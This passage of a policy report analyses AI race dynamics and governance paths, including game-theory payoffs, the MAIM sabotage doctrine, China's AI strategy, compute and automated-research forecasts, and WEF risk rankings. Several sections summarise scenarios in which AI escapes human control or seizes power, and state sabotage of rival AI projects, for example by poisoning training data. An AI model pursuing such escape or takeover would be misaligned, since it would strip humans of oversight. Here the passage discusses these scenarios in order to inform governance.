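| **Careful** | 42.5 | −13.5 | 42.5 | −18 |
| **Fast** | 44.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 | 5 |

If the risk of an AI disaster is 25 per cent, each developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get a payoff of 12.5 instead of the 42.5 they would get if both were careful. At 30 per cent, going fast against a careful rival yields only 35.5, so neither developer gains by going fast if the other is careful. The change happens at about 26 per cent. No one can measure the risk that precisely, so two equally well-informed developers could reach opposite conclusions about whether to race.

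Mutual haste remains stable until the risk reaches about 68 per cent. Between 26 and 68 per cent, the developers can therefore end up in either situation, depending on what each expects of the other.

The developers may also disagree about the risk, and the more optimistic one can then lead both to go fast. A developer that puts the risk at 20 per cent will go fast whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 30 per cent and knows the first will go fast will do the same, because a payoff of 5 is better than −18.

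Hostility can also restart the race. If losing is worth −20 instead of 0, going fast against a careful rival is again slightly better than being careful too at a 30 per cent risk (33.6 against 33). Enmity has the same effect in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

Whether a lack of rules leads to a race thus depends on what the developers believe about the risk, the prize and each other. In the example, at 25 per cent, a fine of 3 for going fast would keep both developers careful, but only if each trusted the other to be careful. The fine would have to exceed 26 for a developer to be better off being careful even when its rival goes fast. A weak rule may therefore be enough for developers who trust each other, but those who don't would need a much stronger one.

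### Four paths and what they require

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four broad paths that governments could take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which regards human extinction as a likely result of building superintelligence soon. Their ratings of the dangers are as follows, with "lock-in" meaning a lasting harmful order such as a global dictatorship:

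| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinated halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-touch regulation** | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Mutual threat of sabotage** | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's personal judgements, and the halt they favour unsurprisingly does best. Readers who don't share their view of the danger can still learn from what they think each path requires.

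A coordinated halt requires governments to see the danger as shared and to be able to check on each other. Barnett and Scher concede that governments lack the political will for a halt, so they first ask for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments ever decide to. A government that doubts AI could escape human control might still want the switch to deal with terrorists. But a government that expects to win the race has reason to oppose even the switch, because others could later press for its use.

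In a US national project, the American government tries to build superintelligence first and use it to control AI development everywhere. The government has to believe that it can keep its lead, make the system safe and turn it into lasting power. Companies also have to join, either for money, for help with security or because the law requires it. Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, including China overtaking the US and a power grab at home. The risk of war is especially hard to avoid, because rivals have more reason to attack the project as it gets closer to success.

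Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, looks for ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. Her proposals include clear thresholds for a pause and an expert board with legal authority to block the training of new models. They address the right problem, since people running a project whose purpose is to win will find it hard to stop. But Congress would have to give the board this power when many legislators would probably fear losing to China.

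Light-touch regulation requires the least of states and companies, since companies compete for profit and the government mostly leaves them alone. Barnett and Scher think this cannot last, because governments will step in once private models affect national security. The US order in June 2026 to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos model fits that prediction. Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about the main hope for this path, that defences will keep up with every weapon that widely available AI helps people to build.

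### Peace through sabotage

On the fourth path, states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They could use cyberattacks, poison training data or, at the extreme, bomb data centres. Supporters call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It seems well suited to a world without rules, because states don't have to sign an agreement or trust each other.

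For the threat to work, a state must be able to discover a dangerous project and disable it in time. Barnett and Scher use "breakout time" for the time a project needs to get decisively ahead. If the breakout time is nine months, and a rival needs five months to discover the project and three to sabotage it, the rival succeeds with a month to spare. If automated research shortens the breakout time to six months, deterrence fails because the rival still needs eight.

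The path also requires AI projects to be secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but insecure enough for rival governments to spy on them and break in. No company or government has much incentive to keep its defences at that level. States could make deterrence more stable by allowing inspections or dismantling some data centres, but that would come close to the kind of agreement that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

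*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims about mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) that people often confuse. The first is that sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The second is that the world should try to strengthen the threat of sabotage. The first claim requires China to act against an American project that would leave China powerless, and the United States then to back down rather than risk a world war. An American president could just as easily counterattack.

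*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND project, argues that the threat is not credible, partly because neither country has an adequate means of attack short of nuclear weapons. It proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. Root's first game gives another reason for doubt, because sabotage in that game is the bad outcome both countries are trying to avoid rather than the thing that keeps the peace.

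Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a path that Barnett and Scher leave out. The United States would make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter hostile uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy does not need China's cooperation or assume that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. But it would do little against a misaligned system built by an American company.

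### Is China racing for the frontier?

Most of these models assume that both countries want to develop AGI first. China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, suggests a different priority. *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (Sheehan) observes that the plan does not present AGI as the source of the changes it promises and has relatively little on frontier AI. The plan mostly concerns the use of existing AI in the economy and society. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes Chinese officials as focused on state control and wide domestic use.

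The plan's omission of the subject is weaker evidence of Beijing's priorities than it seems. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke points out that the plan does not mention chips either, yet chips are clearly important to Beijing.

Spending is better evidence. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese companies cannot match this, so they compete on efficient models, worldwide adoption and the use of AI in cars, phones and robots. China may have goals other than AGI, or it may only lack the money and chips to pursue it. Its response when the United States relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 chip suggests other goals. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, whereas a government determined to reach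 AGI first above all else would probably have bought every chip it could get.

Other sources see much more Chinese interest in frontier AI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes frontier research and wide adoption as inseparable parts of a single policy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang commits DeepSeek to building AGI. Bloomberg had not verified the posts about the transcript (Fortune, 2026), but a source gave the South China Morning Post a similar account of what Liang told investors.

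In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He also says they see themselves as fast followers that can let American labs deal with the hard problems of alignment and security and then build on the results.

If fast following made coming second better than coming first, so that *B* exceeded *A* in the model by Abraham and her co-authors, care would be the best choice for each country whatever the other did, and the race would disappear. More realistically, only China would see an advantage in following, while the United States would still want to lead and would have more reason to guard its models.

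CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the United States focuses on the frontier and China on adoption, but argues that this contrast obscures weaknesses in both strategies. The contrast also obscures differences within China, where the evidence for an adoption strategy comes mostly from the government and the evidence for a race to AGI comes mostly from companies. Sullivan and Feldman therefore seem right to treat China's strategy as an open question in their eight worlds.

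### Do companies hold back without a treaty?

Companies have accepted some limits that no treaty requires, notably their frontier safety frameworks. Like the company in the worked example, they have promised to be careful, but rivals and governments often can't tell what the promise means.

Hastings-Woodhouse examined the frameworks in September 2025. Some provided for a halt to development if a model reached a dangerous capability, but did not always define the threshold. Anthropic had not yet specified what would put a model in its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. Elon Musk's xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response.

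The frameworks also differed in how often companies had to test their models. The intervals were measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI had to test after every doubling, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase.

Government pressure had not closed these gaps. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results but did not specify which tests to run, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could make companies' commitments easier to check, though it is hard to know whether the companies would have hired them without government pressure.

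So far, companies have shown more restraint in how they release models than in how fast they develop them. The race models predict this, because adding safeguards to a finished product reduces a company's lead much less than pausing research does. The $650 billion in planned spending is difficult to reconcile with a general slowdown. Scenarios in which companies ignore all danger are too simple, but there is little evidence for scenarios in which they voluntarily stop frontier development.

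### Is it an arms race?

Some critics think "arms race" is the wrong description. The Green European Journal suggests that China may be taking a different approach toward a different goal. It also argues that Silicon Valley has used the threat of Chinese progress to fight regulation at home.

It is also uncertain how much the winner of a race would gain. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, questions whether superintelligence would give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning permanent dominance over the others. He says that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept. If they are right, the difference between *A* and *B* is smaller than many scenarios assume, and countries have less reason to rush. Sarah Kreps disputes that a race must be destabilising, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence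 Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

Sheehan nevertheless considers the prisoner's dilemma real. The critics' arguments do not rule out a race, which requires only that one side believes in the prize and the other fears being left behind. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Bessent has said it is "all over" if the United States loses AI to China. The Green European Journal itself cites estimates that Chinese labs are only three to six months behind, so American leaders see a close competitor whatever Beijing intends.

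Recent diplomacy fits both views. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on those guardrails in November. They also discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition, so it is unclear whether they fear the same thing. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Countries in an arms race can also behave this way, as Washington and Moscow did when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while building new ones.

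"Race" fairly describes the leading American companies and probably some Chinese ones. Calling it an "arms race" also implies that both governments seek a decisive military advantage, and the evidence of this is weaker for China. The difference affects what scenario writers should expect from negotiations. If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, it would give up much less by accepting a limit on only the largest training runs than the arms race scenarios suggest. It might still refuse, because such a limit could make the American lead permanent.

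## What the scenarios assume about how fast AI improves

International rules take years to negotiate, as the 13 years of UN talks on autonomous weapons show. In *AI 2027*, only eight months pass between China's theft of an American model and the decision on whether to keep using Agent-4. Choosing such a pace nearly rules out a negotiated treaty, whatever the scenario assumes about rivalry or distrust. If progress is slow, governments can fail to agree at several conferences and still reach a treaty in time.

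Speed also affects how much governments want an agreement. In *Plateau*, CFG's slowest scenario, officials decide by late 2026 that AI will not give anyone a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. They then have little reason to sign a treaty, even though they have plenty of time for one. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Fast progress makes the dilemma worse, because the proof may arrive only shortly before the harm.

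Scenario writers usually describe the pace of progress with three quantities: the growth in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the extent to which AI automates AI research, and the time followers need to catch up with the leader.

### Growth in training compute

CFG estimates the size of the largest training run completed each year. The starting point is 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, the estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Each scenario has its own growth factor, which shrinks every year because electricity, advanced chips and good data become harder to find. In *Arms race*, for example, compute grows 3.25-fold in 2025, and the factor is then multiplied by 0.875 each year, which gives 2.84-fold growth in 2026 and 2.49-fold in 2027. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these growth factors.

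| Scenario | Growth factor in 2025 | Yearly change in the factor | Largest run in 2027 | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | 2.5 | × 0.7 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| **Big AI** | 3 | × 0.8 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| **Diplomacy** | 3.25 | × 0.85 | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| **Arms race** | 3.25 | × 0.875 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 7.3 × 10²⁸ |
| **Take-off** | 3.5 | × 0.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

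The calculation assumes the slowdown starts in 2026. If it started in 2025, the 2030 figures for *Arms race* and *Take-off* would be about half as large. CFG also adjusts some endings for events in the story, such as the invasion of Taiwan, so its own yearly estimates can differ from these.

By 2030 the largest run in *Take-off* is more than 300 times the size of the one in *Plateau*. Most of this gap comes from how quickly growth slows, which is the less obvious assumption. Starting with a yearly growth factor of 3.5 instead of 2.5 makes the 2030 run about 7.5 times larger, while multiplying that factor by 0.9 each year instead of 0.7 makes it about 43 times larger. In *Plateau* the growth factor falls below 1 in 2028, so the largest runs start shrinking that year, and the 2030 run is barely bigger than Grok 3's.

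The events in the stories do not always match the stated growth rates. At the start of 2027 in *Plateau*, the leading company launches a training run five times as large as any public model's, although the stated growth for that year is only about 1.2-fold. In *Take-off*, flagship models have used more than 10²⁹ operations by mid-2028, a level that the rates do not reach until 2030. That total includes many rounds of later training, which may explain part of the difference. These mismatches support CFG's advice to compare the scenarios with each other rather than rely on any single number.

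CFG took its upper limit of about 10²⁹ operations for 2030 from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the electricity available to a single large site could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, and a network of sites up to 2 × 10³⁰. The 2030 run in *Take-off* therefore exceeds CFG's limit but stays within these power estimates. Compute also grows more slowly in *Take-off* than it would on current trends. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, written in 2025, projects that if those trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. The 2030 run in *Take-off* is only about 380 times larger than Grok 3's, so the scenario must get much of its speed from something other than compute.

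*AI 2027* assumes similar amounts of training compute. In its scenario, the best public model in late 2025 is trained with 10²⁷ operations, and the leading company is building data centres for a training run of 10²⁸. CFG's two fastest scenarios reach that level in 2027.

Compute growth matters for international rules because many proposals would restrict models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Suppose negotiators set the limit at the size of the largest training run in 2024 and need three years to agree. When the treaty takes effect, the largest run is five times the limit in *Plateau* and 31 times in *Take-off*. With better algorithms, developers can also build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay below the limit.

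### When AI does the research

CFG uses RE-Bench for the automation of AI research. This test from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, consists of seven machine learning research tasks that human experts have also attempted. A score of 0 means the AI system did not improve on the solution it was given, and 1 means it matched a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75.

In CFG's slower scenarios, the score rises by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year, and in the faster ones by 0.2 to 0.25. *Take-off* has a score of about 1.21 at the end of 2025, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. That first increase of 0.46 is about twice the yearly gain CFG says it assumes for fast progress. CFG expects the test to stop being informative at a score of about 1.7.

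A RE-Bench score doesn't measure speed, and CFG gives no formula for converting it into a speed-up. CFG's parameter for automated AI R&D requires AI to be able to make the whole research process at least three times faster, which is much harder than speeding up some of the tasks. Suppose 60 per cent of a research project's time goes on tasks that AI can do ten times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 6 + 40 = 46 per cent of the original time, which makes it only 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

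The remaining 40 per cent might include choosing a research question or waiting for an experiment to finish. RE-Bench is a poor measure of such work, because its tasks have clear goals and a computer can score them. It also has only seven tasks, so one can distort the result. CFG suspected this had happened with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that seemed to do unusually well. At the top of the scale, the scores don't distinguish a good outcome from a terrible one. The two endings of *Take-off* have identical scores from 2029 on, although people prosper in one and lose control of the world in the other. CFG calls the scores illustrations rather than predictions.

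In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors directly assume that AI speeds up AI research. Their "progress multiplier" is the rate at which a company's algorithms improve, divided by the rate without help from AI. The multiplier for the fictional company OpenBrain is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 10 in mid-2027, when AI does most of the company's research. One month then brings as much algorithmic progress as ten months would have without AI.

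Faster AI research can accelerate itself by producing AI systems that are better at research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines the hypothesis that this becomes a runaway process once AI can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing questions to testing the results. Better AI speeds up the work, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and whether the process runs away depends on which effect is stronger.

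In an invented example, the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, each generation doubles the speed of research, and each requires 50 per cent more work than the one before. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third less than seven. Six generations take a little over three years, compared with almost 21 years without AI's help. But if the work tripled each time, progress would slow down even though AI was doing more of the research, with the second generation taking 18 months and the third 27.

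Nobody has measured these two effects well enough to know which case applies. *When AI Builds AI*, based on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but it recommends preparing for one. It also notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so governments might not learn of an acceleration until after it has started.

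### How quickly followers catch up

A three-month lead matters much more in a fast scenario than in a slow one. If the leading company is three months ahead of its closest rival when it reaches a tenfold speed-up, it makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace in the next three months, while the rival makes three. Its lead grows from three months of progress to 30. Once the rival also works ten times as fast, it can cover that distance in three months. The leader's advantage is large but brief, unless it keeps accelerating or uses the time to stop the rival.

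Followers can also copy the leader, as China does in *AI 2027* by stealing a model. In CFG's *Decentralised mayhem*, rivals hire the leader's researchers, and one rival matches the leader's breakthrough after four months. Even in *Take-off*, CFG's fastest scenario, the leader does not win everything. The Chinese company UnboundAI takes only two months to respond to the American superintelligence, although both companies have almost fully automated their research. By then the US government has largely given up hope of a decisive advantage.

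The assumption about how quickly followers can catch up determines which countries an agreement must include. If followers need years, the leader can slow down on its own, as the United States does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but it also has less reason to accept binding limits. If followers need two months, a pause by one country achieves almost nothing, and a treaty has to include every country that could catch up. The leader may be more willing to sign such a treaty, because it can expect to lose its advantage anyway.

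### Three doctrines

Beliefs about how fast AI will improve often come with beliefs about who will control it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert views into three groups in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Co-author Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon, some between 2026 and 2029, and expect its developers to control it. They argue that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up. The leader could then develop weapons that easily disable every opponent. Some supporters hope for an agreement, but only after the United States and its allies have clearly won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would then offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on the spread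 of the technology.

Supporters of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace but think that nobody will be able to control the resulting AI. It could seize power suddenly, or people could gradually hand over their economies and governments to it. On this view, winning the race is worthless, and a deal made afterwards would come too late.

The replacement doctrine is the view that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. Its supporters tend to expect slower progress, and they worry more about unemployment, concentrated wealth and manipulation than about a final victory for one state. Governments can deal with most of these problems through national laws, so the lack of a treaty is much less dangerous if this view is right.

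Most scenarios fit one of these doctrines. *Plateau* and *Big AI* fit the replacement doctrine, and the race ending of *AI 2027* clearly fits the extinction doctrine. The governments in *Arms race* act on the dominance doctrine, whether or not it is true in their world. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap and that many experts hedge between them.

The doctrines are least helpful for a future in which AI improves slowly and people still lose control. Amadori and colleagues place a gradual handover of power under the extinction doctrine, but this does not require superintelligence by 2029. A government that accepts the replacement doctrine's slower timetable could conclude that it has decades to negotiate, but by the time it does so, it might already depend on systems it can't switch off.

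### Slow institutions and fast technology

AI and society can also change at very different speeds. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

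Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings, machines and jobs to suit them, which took decades. A hospital may similarly need years to adopt an AI system that already works well, because it has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, governments have more time than capability curves suggest, but they still need to use it. The three recommend reforming institutions and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This advice is well suited to a world without common rules because a country can improve its resilience without anyone else's consent.

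The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is strongest for hospitals, schools and ordinary companies. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can use its own new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. It is also weaker for attackers, who need no one's approval. The dangers in race scenarios come mostly from AI research and attackers. Slow adoption elsewhere would give governments more time to deal with unemployment, but not necessarily more time to respond to a stolen model.

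### Where the trends stand in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

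METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It has grown faster since. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies devoted a large share of their compute to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and gained less by shifting more to it. In November 2026 METR still found exponential growth on some capabilities, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

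Whether the time horizon doubles every seven months or every four matters a lot to anyone planning negotiations. From GPT-5's level, a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) is just over six doublings away. AI would reach it around March 2029 at the slower rate and around September 2027 at the faster one.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from 3 to 30 minutes was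 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed the easier stretch some time ago, so it can't explain the growth in 2026.

METR's latest tests also support the idea of a chasm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, but according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

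The most direct evidence on automated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. They attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI.

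The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. With models from all developers included, progress was 1.4 times as fast. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

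*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027* and that AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself. That is possible, but the two multipliers measure different things. METR compares Anthropic with its own past, when AI was already helping a little, and counts every cause of faster progress, whereas *AI 2027* compares OpenBrain with an imaginary company that has no AI help and counts only progress in algorithms. METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could be behind the scenario or ahead of it. Even the top of the range only equals the threefold speed-up in CFG's definition of automated AI R&D.

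These trends contradict the pace of *Plateau*, in which progress has flattened by late 2026, but they fit part of its explanation. In that scenario, companies train AI on tasks that software can check, and the skills carry over poorly to other tasks. Real models have improved far more than those in the scenario, but they seem to share the weakness on tasks that need judgement. If AI research depends heavily on judgement, the speed-up at Anthropic could level off well before it reaches the tenfold rate in *AI 2027*.

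The evidence fits CFG's faster scenarios, but it cannot yet show which is closest to reality. At CFG's rates, the largest training run of 2026 would use about 4.1 × 10²⁷ operations in *Diplomacy*, 4.3 × 10²⁷ in *Arms race* and 5.1 × 10²⁷ in *Take-off*. Leading companies seldom publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish between these figures.

Governments may find it even harder to follow the automation of research, and no international rule requires a developer to let anyone check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence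 that METR found most informative.

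## Annual risk lists built from surveys

Governments that cannot follow AI research closely still have to judge how urgent its dangers are. Annual risk lists show roughly what officials and other influential people think. The organisers send a fixed list of dangers to hundreds of business leaders, officials and academics, then rank the dangers by the answers they receive. The best-known list is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the 21st edition, which came out on 14 January.

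### From questionnaire to ranking

The World Economic Forum recruits survey respondents from its own network of companies, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society groups. It received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025, and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates, empty forms and responses completed in under two minutes. That minimum is lenient, because respondents must give 66 ratings in the severity section alone, and someone who finished in two minutes would have spent less than two seconds on each.

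A "global risk" is a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. The list defines 33 of them. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers intended and unintended harm from advances in AI, so a biased hiring tool and a superintelligence that escapes human control fall under the same item.

For 2026, survey respondents chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale. For the next two years and the next ten, they rated each risk from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity). The Forum ranked the risks by their average rating, the severity score. All respondents' answers count equally, so the 495 respondents from business have about four times the influence of the 124 from government.

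The Forum measured severity by asking respondents to estimate the "likely impact" of each risk over the period, which they could understand in two ways. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2036 could answer 7, because the impact would be total, or 2, because it probably won't happen. The average mixes both kinds of answer, and the problem is worst for dangers that are unlikely but extreme, which is how many people see the loss of control over AI.

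The scores are also close together. In the ten-year ranking, societal polarisation is 9th with an average of 5.12 and geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals) is 19th with 4.57, a difference of about 0.055 points per place. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is typical for a seven-point scale, chance alone could move an average based on 1,105 people by almost 0.1 in either direction, enough to shift a risk by a place or two.

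Each respondent also saw ten risks drawn at random and chose up to five others that each risk was likely to trigger. About 280 of the 934 respondents considered any given risk. The Forum drew the results as a network, leaving out links that fewer than a quarter of respondents chose. Inequality had the most connections for the second year running, but the tally counts links in both directions, so it doesn't show whether inequality mainly causes other problems or results from them.

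### AI is 30th over two years and 5th over ten

Respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The World Economic Forum calls this "the largest rise in ranking over time". The same people gave both sets of ratings in the same questionnaire, so the 25-place rise is between the two time horizons, not since an earlier survey. Respondents expect AI to be a much greater danger, relative to the other risks on the list, by 2036 than by 2028.

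The rankings have hardly changed between editions. AI first had its own item in the 2024 edition. Before that, it was one of several examples under "frontier technologies".

| Edition | AI over two years | AI over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 29th | 6th |
| **2025** | 31st | 6th |
| **2026** | 30th | 5th |

These figures suggest that respondents keep pushing back the date at which they expect serious harm from AI. The two-year period in the 2024 edition ended in 2026, and the one in the latest edition ends in 2028. If respondents thought that serious harm was getting closer, its two-year rank should have risen by now. But ranks are relative, so concern about AI could still have grown in absolute terms.

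The Forum offers two explanations for the low two-year rank. Respondents may see the dangers of AI as distant, or they may count them under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. A separate question gives some support to the first explanation, as 32 per cent of respondents expected a calm or stable outlook for technological risks over two years but only 18 per cent did over ten. The second is also plausible, because AI contributes to both misinformation, which ranks 2nd over two years, and cyber insecurity, which ranks 6th. Leaders are therefore probably worried about AI in the near future, even though it ranks 30th.

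### Eighth place with 4 per cent

AI does much better in the question about 2026, where it entered the top ten for the first time.

| Risk | Chosen as top risk for 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geoeconomic confrontation** | 18% | 1 | 19 |
| **State-based armed conflict** | 14% | 5 | 12 |
| **Extreme weather events** | 8% | 4 | 1 |
| **Societal polarisation** | 7% | 3 | 9 |
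| **Misinformation and disinformation** | 7% | 2 | 4 |
| **Economic downturn** | 5% | 11 | 24 |
| **Erosion of human rights or civic freedoms** | 4% | 8 | 16 |
| **Adverse outcomes of AI** | 4% | 30 | 5 |
| **Cyber insecurity** | 3% | 6 | 8 |
| **Inequality** | 3% | 7 | 7 |

One percentage point represents 13 respondents. About 52 chose AI, so 13 more would have brought it roughly level with economic downturn in 6th place, and 13 fewer would have brought it level with cyber insecurity in 9th. Even in a random sample of this size, a share of 4 per cent has a margin of error of about one point. The 23 risks below the top ten each received 2 per cent or less, so their order means very little. The top two places are more secure, because armed conflict is four points behind geoeconomic confrontation and six ahead of extreme weather.

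AI ranks 8th for 2026, 30th for the period to 2028 and 5th for the period to 2036, partly because the first question is about the likelihood of a crisis and the other two are about severity. The first ranking also counts single choices, while the other two use average ratings. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, four rate AI 7 and choose it as their top risk, while the other 96 rate it 3. Everyone rates pollution 4, but nobody chooses it as the top risk. AI then ranks above pollution on the single-choice question, by four votes to none, but below it on average rating, with 3.16 against 4. In the real results, pollution similarly ranks 9th over two years but only 24th in the single-choice question.

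A small group of specialists alarmed about AI can therefore affect the single-choice ranking but barely change the average severity scores. Averaging makes the scores more accurate if the specialists exaggerate, but less accurate if they know something the other respondents don't.

### How changes to the list affect the ranking

The World Economic Forum adds, merges, splits and renames items on its list from year to year. In the latest edition, it renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" to "cyber insecurity", which it says was meant to update and clarify the risk. The 2024 edition had also used that name.

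Many respondents probably read "cyber espionage and warfare" as something that states do to each other. "Cyber insecurity" more obviously includes criminals who hold a hospital's computers for ransom. The item entered the top ten of the single-choice question in the same year that its name changed, so nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to greater fear and how much to the broader wording. The Forum says that the basic concept of each risk has stayed "broadly consistent", but a change in wording can still affect how people answer.

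Armed conflict is another example. The 2024 edition listed "interstate armed conflict", meaning war between countries. The 2025 edition replaced it with "state-based armed conflict", which also covers civil wars, coups and terrorism. A broader item attracts more concern, even if the world is no more violent.

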